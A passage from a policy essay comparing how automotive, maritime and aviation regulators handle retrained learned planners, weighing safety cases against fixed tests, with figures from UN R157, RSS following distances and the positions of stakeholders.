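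The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system to avoid this. Authorities would audit how a company handles data, training, testing and changes, and would not have to re-approve each new model, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Companies could fix dangerous behaviour quickly, but the system would rely on them to notice when an update is dangerous. Waymo took weeks to notice that its August 2025 release had made cars pass school buses. A sensible compromise would be to allow small updates based on the audit, but require a fresh assessment when the new planner's setpoints differ from the old one's in any scenario linked to a serious hazard. Developers could find those differences by running both versions on the same simulated scenarios.

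In the United States, a company can send out a software update without asking NHTSA for permission. Even if the company files a recall report, the new software doesn't have to pass an approval test.

Flag states usually delegate much of ship inspection to classification societies, private bodies that set technical rules and survey ships against them. The societies' common rules require changes to important onboard software to be controlled and documented. The IMO code is still voluntary, so there is no binding international rule on when a retrained planner needs a new risk assessment. The planner clearly needs one if retraining changes how close the ship passes to others, because the existing assessment depends on that distance.

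Aviation has the strictest rules for design changes. Authorities classify changes as minor or major, and a change to software whose failure could be catastrophic will often be major. Under DO-178C, the developer analyzes everything the change could affect and verifies those parts again. Retraining may affect the whole network, so all of it may need repeat verification. This makes frequent retraining expensive, which is one reason to freeze a network before installation. Aircraft may keep flying with a known weakness while a fix is being verified, so the operator would need a temporary restriction, such as keeping the planner off in certain conditions.

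### Safety cases or fixed tests

The UN rules lean towards the flexible approach. The group's Japanese co-chair, presenting them in March 2026, said they rely more on the management system, safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026)). The European Union had already moved in this direction in 2022. Its regulation on automated driving (EUR-Lex) gives the complexity of these systems as the reason for adding manufacturers' documentation to performance tests.

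Fixed tests are less reliable for learned planners because a developer can include the published scenarios in the training data, deliberately or not. A planner trained on a regulator's 50 scenarios may pass them all but fail when a pedestrian starts half a metre further to the left. A safety case can address dangers specific to one system, such as the shared camera in the wet-road example, which no general list of tests would include. It can also change as the company learns from incidents.

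Fixed requirements are nevertheless easier to enforce. An earlier UN rule, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, has a table of minimum following distances. The version reproduced by Lexploria requires a gap of 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, or 26.7 m. Inspectors can check compliance by measuring the gap, and different inspectors will get the same answer.

The required 26.7 m at 60 km/h is enough only in some conditions, though. By the RSS formula, with the same response time, acceleration and front-car braking as in the earlier example, the rear car needs about 17 m if it can brake at 6 m/s², but about 30 m if it can manage only 4 m/s². The table is a useful minimum, but a car with worn tyres could follow a compliant setpoint and still hit the car in front.

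Consumer Reports and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation agree that the comparison with a careful human driver needs objective criteria, but they disagree about what should happen before a car goes on sale. Consumer Reports fears that, without independent evaluation, a safety case would become a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. It asks NHTSA to consider evaluating manufacturers' safety claims itself or requiring outside experts to do so.

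The Alliance for Automotive Innovation opposes requiring approval before deployment in the United States. It argues that NHTSA lacks the legal authority, that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in such depth, and that long reviews would delay cars that could save lives. The concern about capacity is serious, because a review adds little if the assessor can't challenge the argument about shared sensors. But training assessors is a better response than doing without them, since the manufacturer has a strong interest in finding its own argument convincing.

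The alliance's position on measurement also seems inconsistent. It calls the human-driver standard too vague and would rely, for now, on the "absence of unreasonable risk". That phrase has a longer history in American law, but an engineer can't use either standard to decide whether 44 or 50 km/h is acceptable on a wet street.

Regulators can combine fixed tests with a safety case. The tests set a minimum standard for every car, with exact values drawn at random from a published range so that developers can't train on them. The safety case then has to cover what the tests leave out. China appears to be moving towards more detailed rules. At the January 2026 session of the UN working party, its representative described a national regulation that builds on the global draft and adds more specific provisions (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). The United States has so far chosen to prepare voluntary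 guidance instead, with comments open until 31 July 2027.

According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UN group responsible for the next round of amendments was due to hold its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, with an agenda that included end-to-end systems and the assessment of the "competent and careful" standard. The group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. Manufacturers seeking approval before then will have to apply rules that have no special provisions for planners whose decisions nobody can trace.
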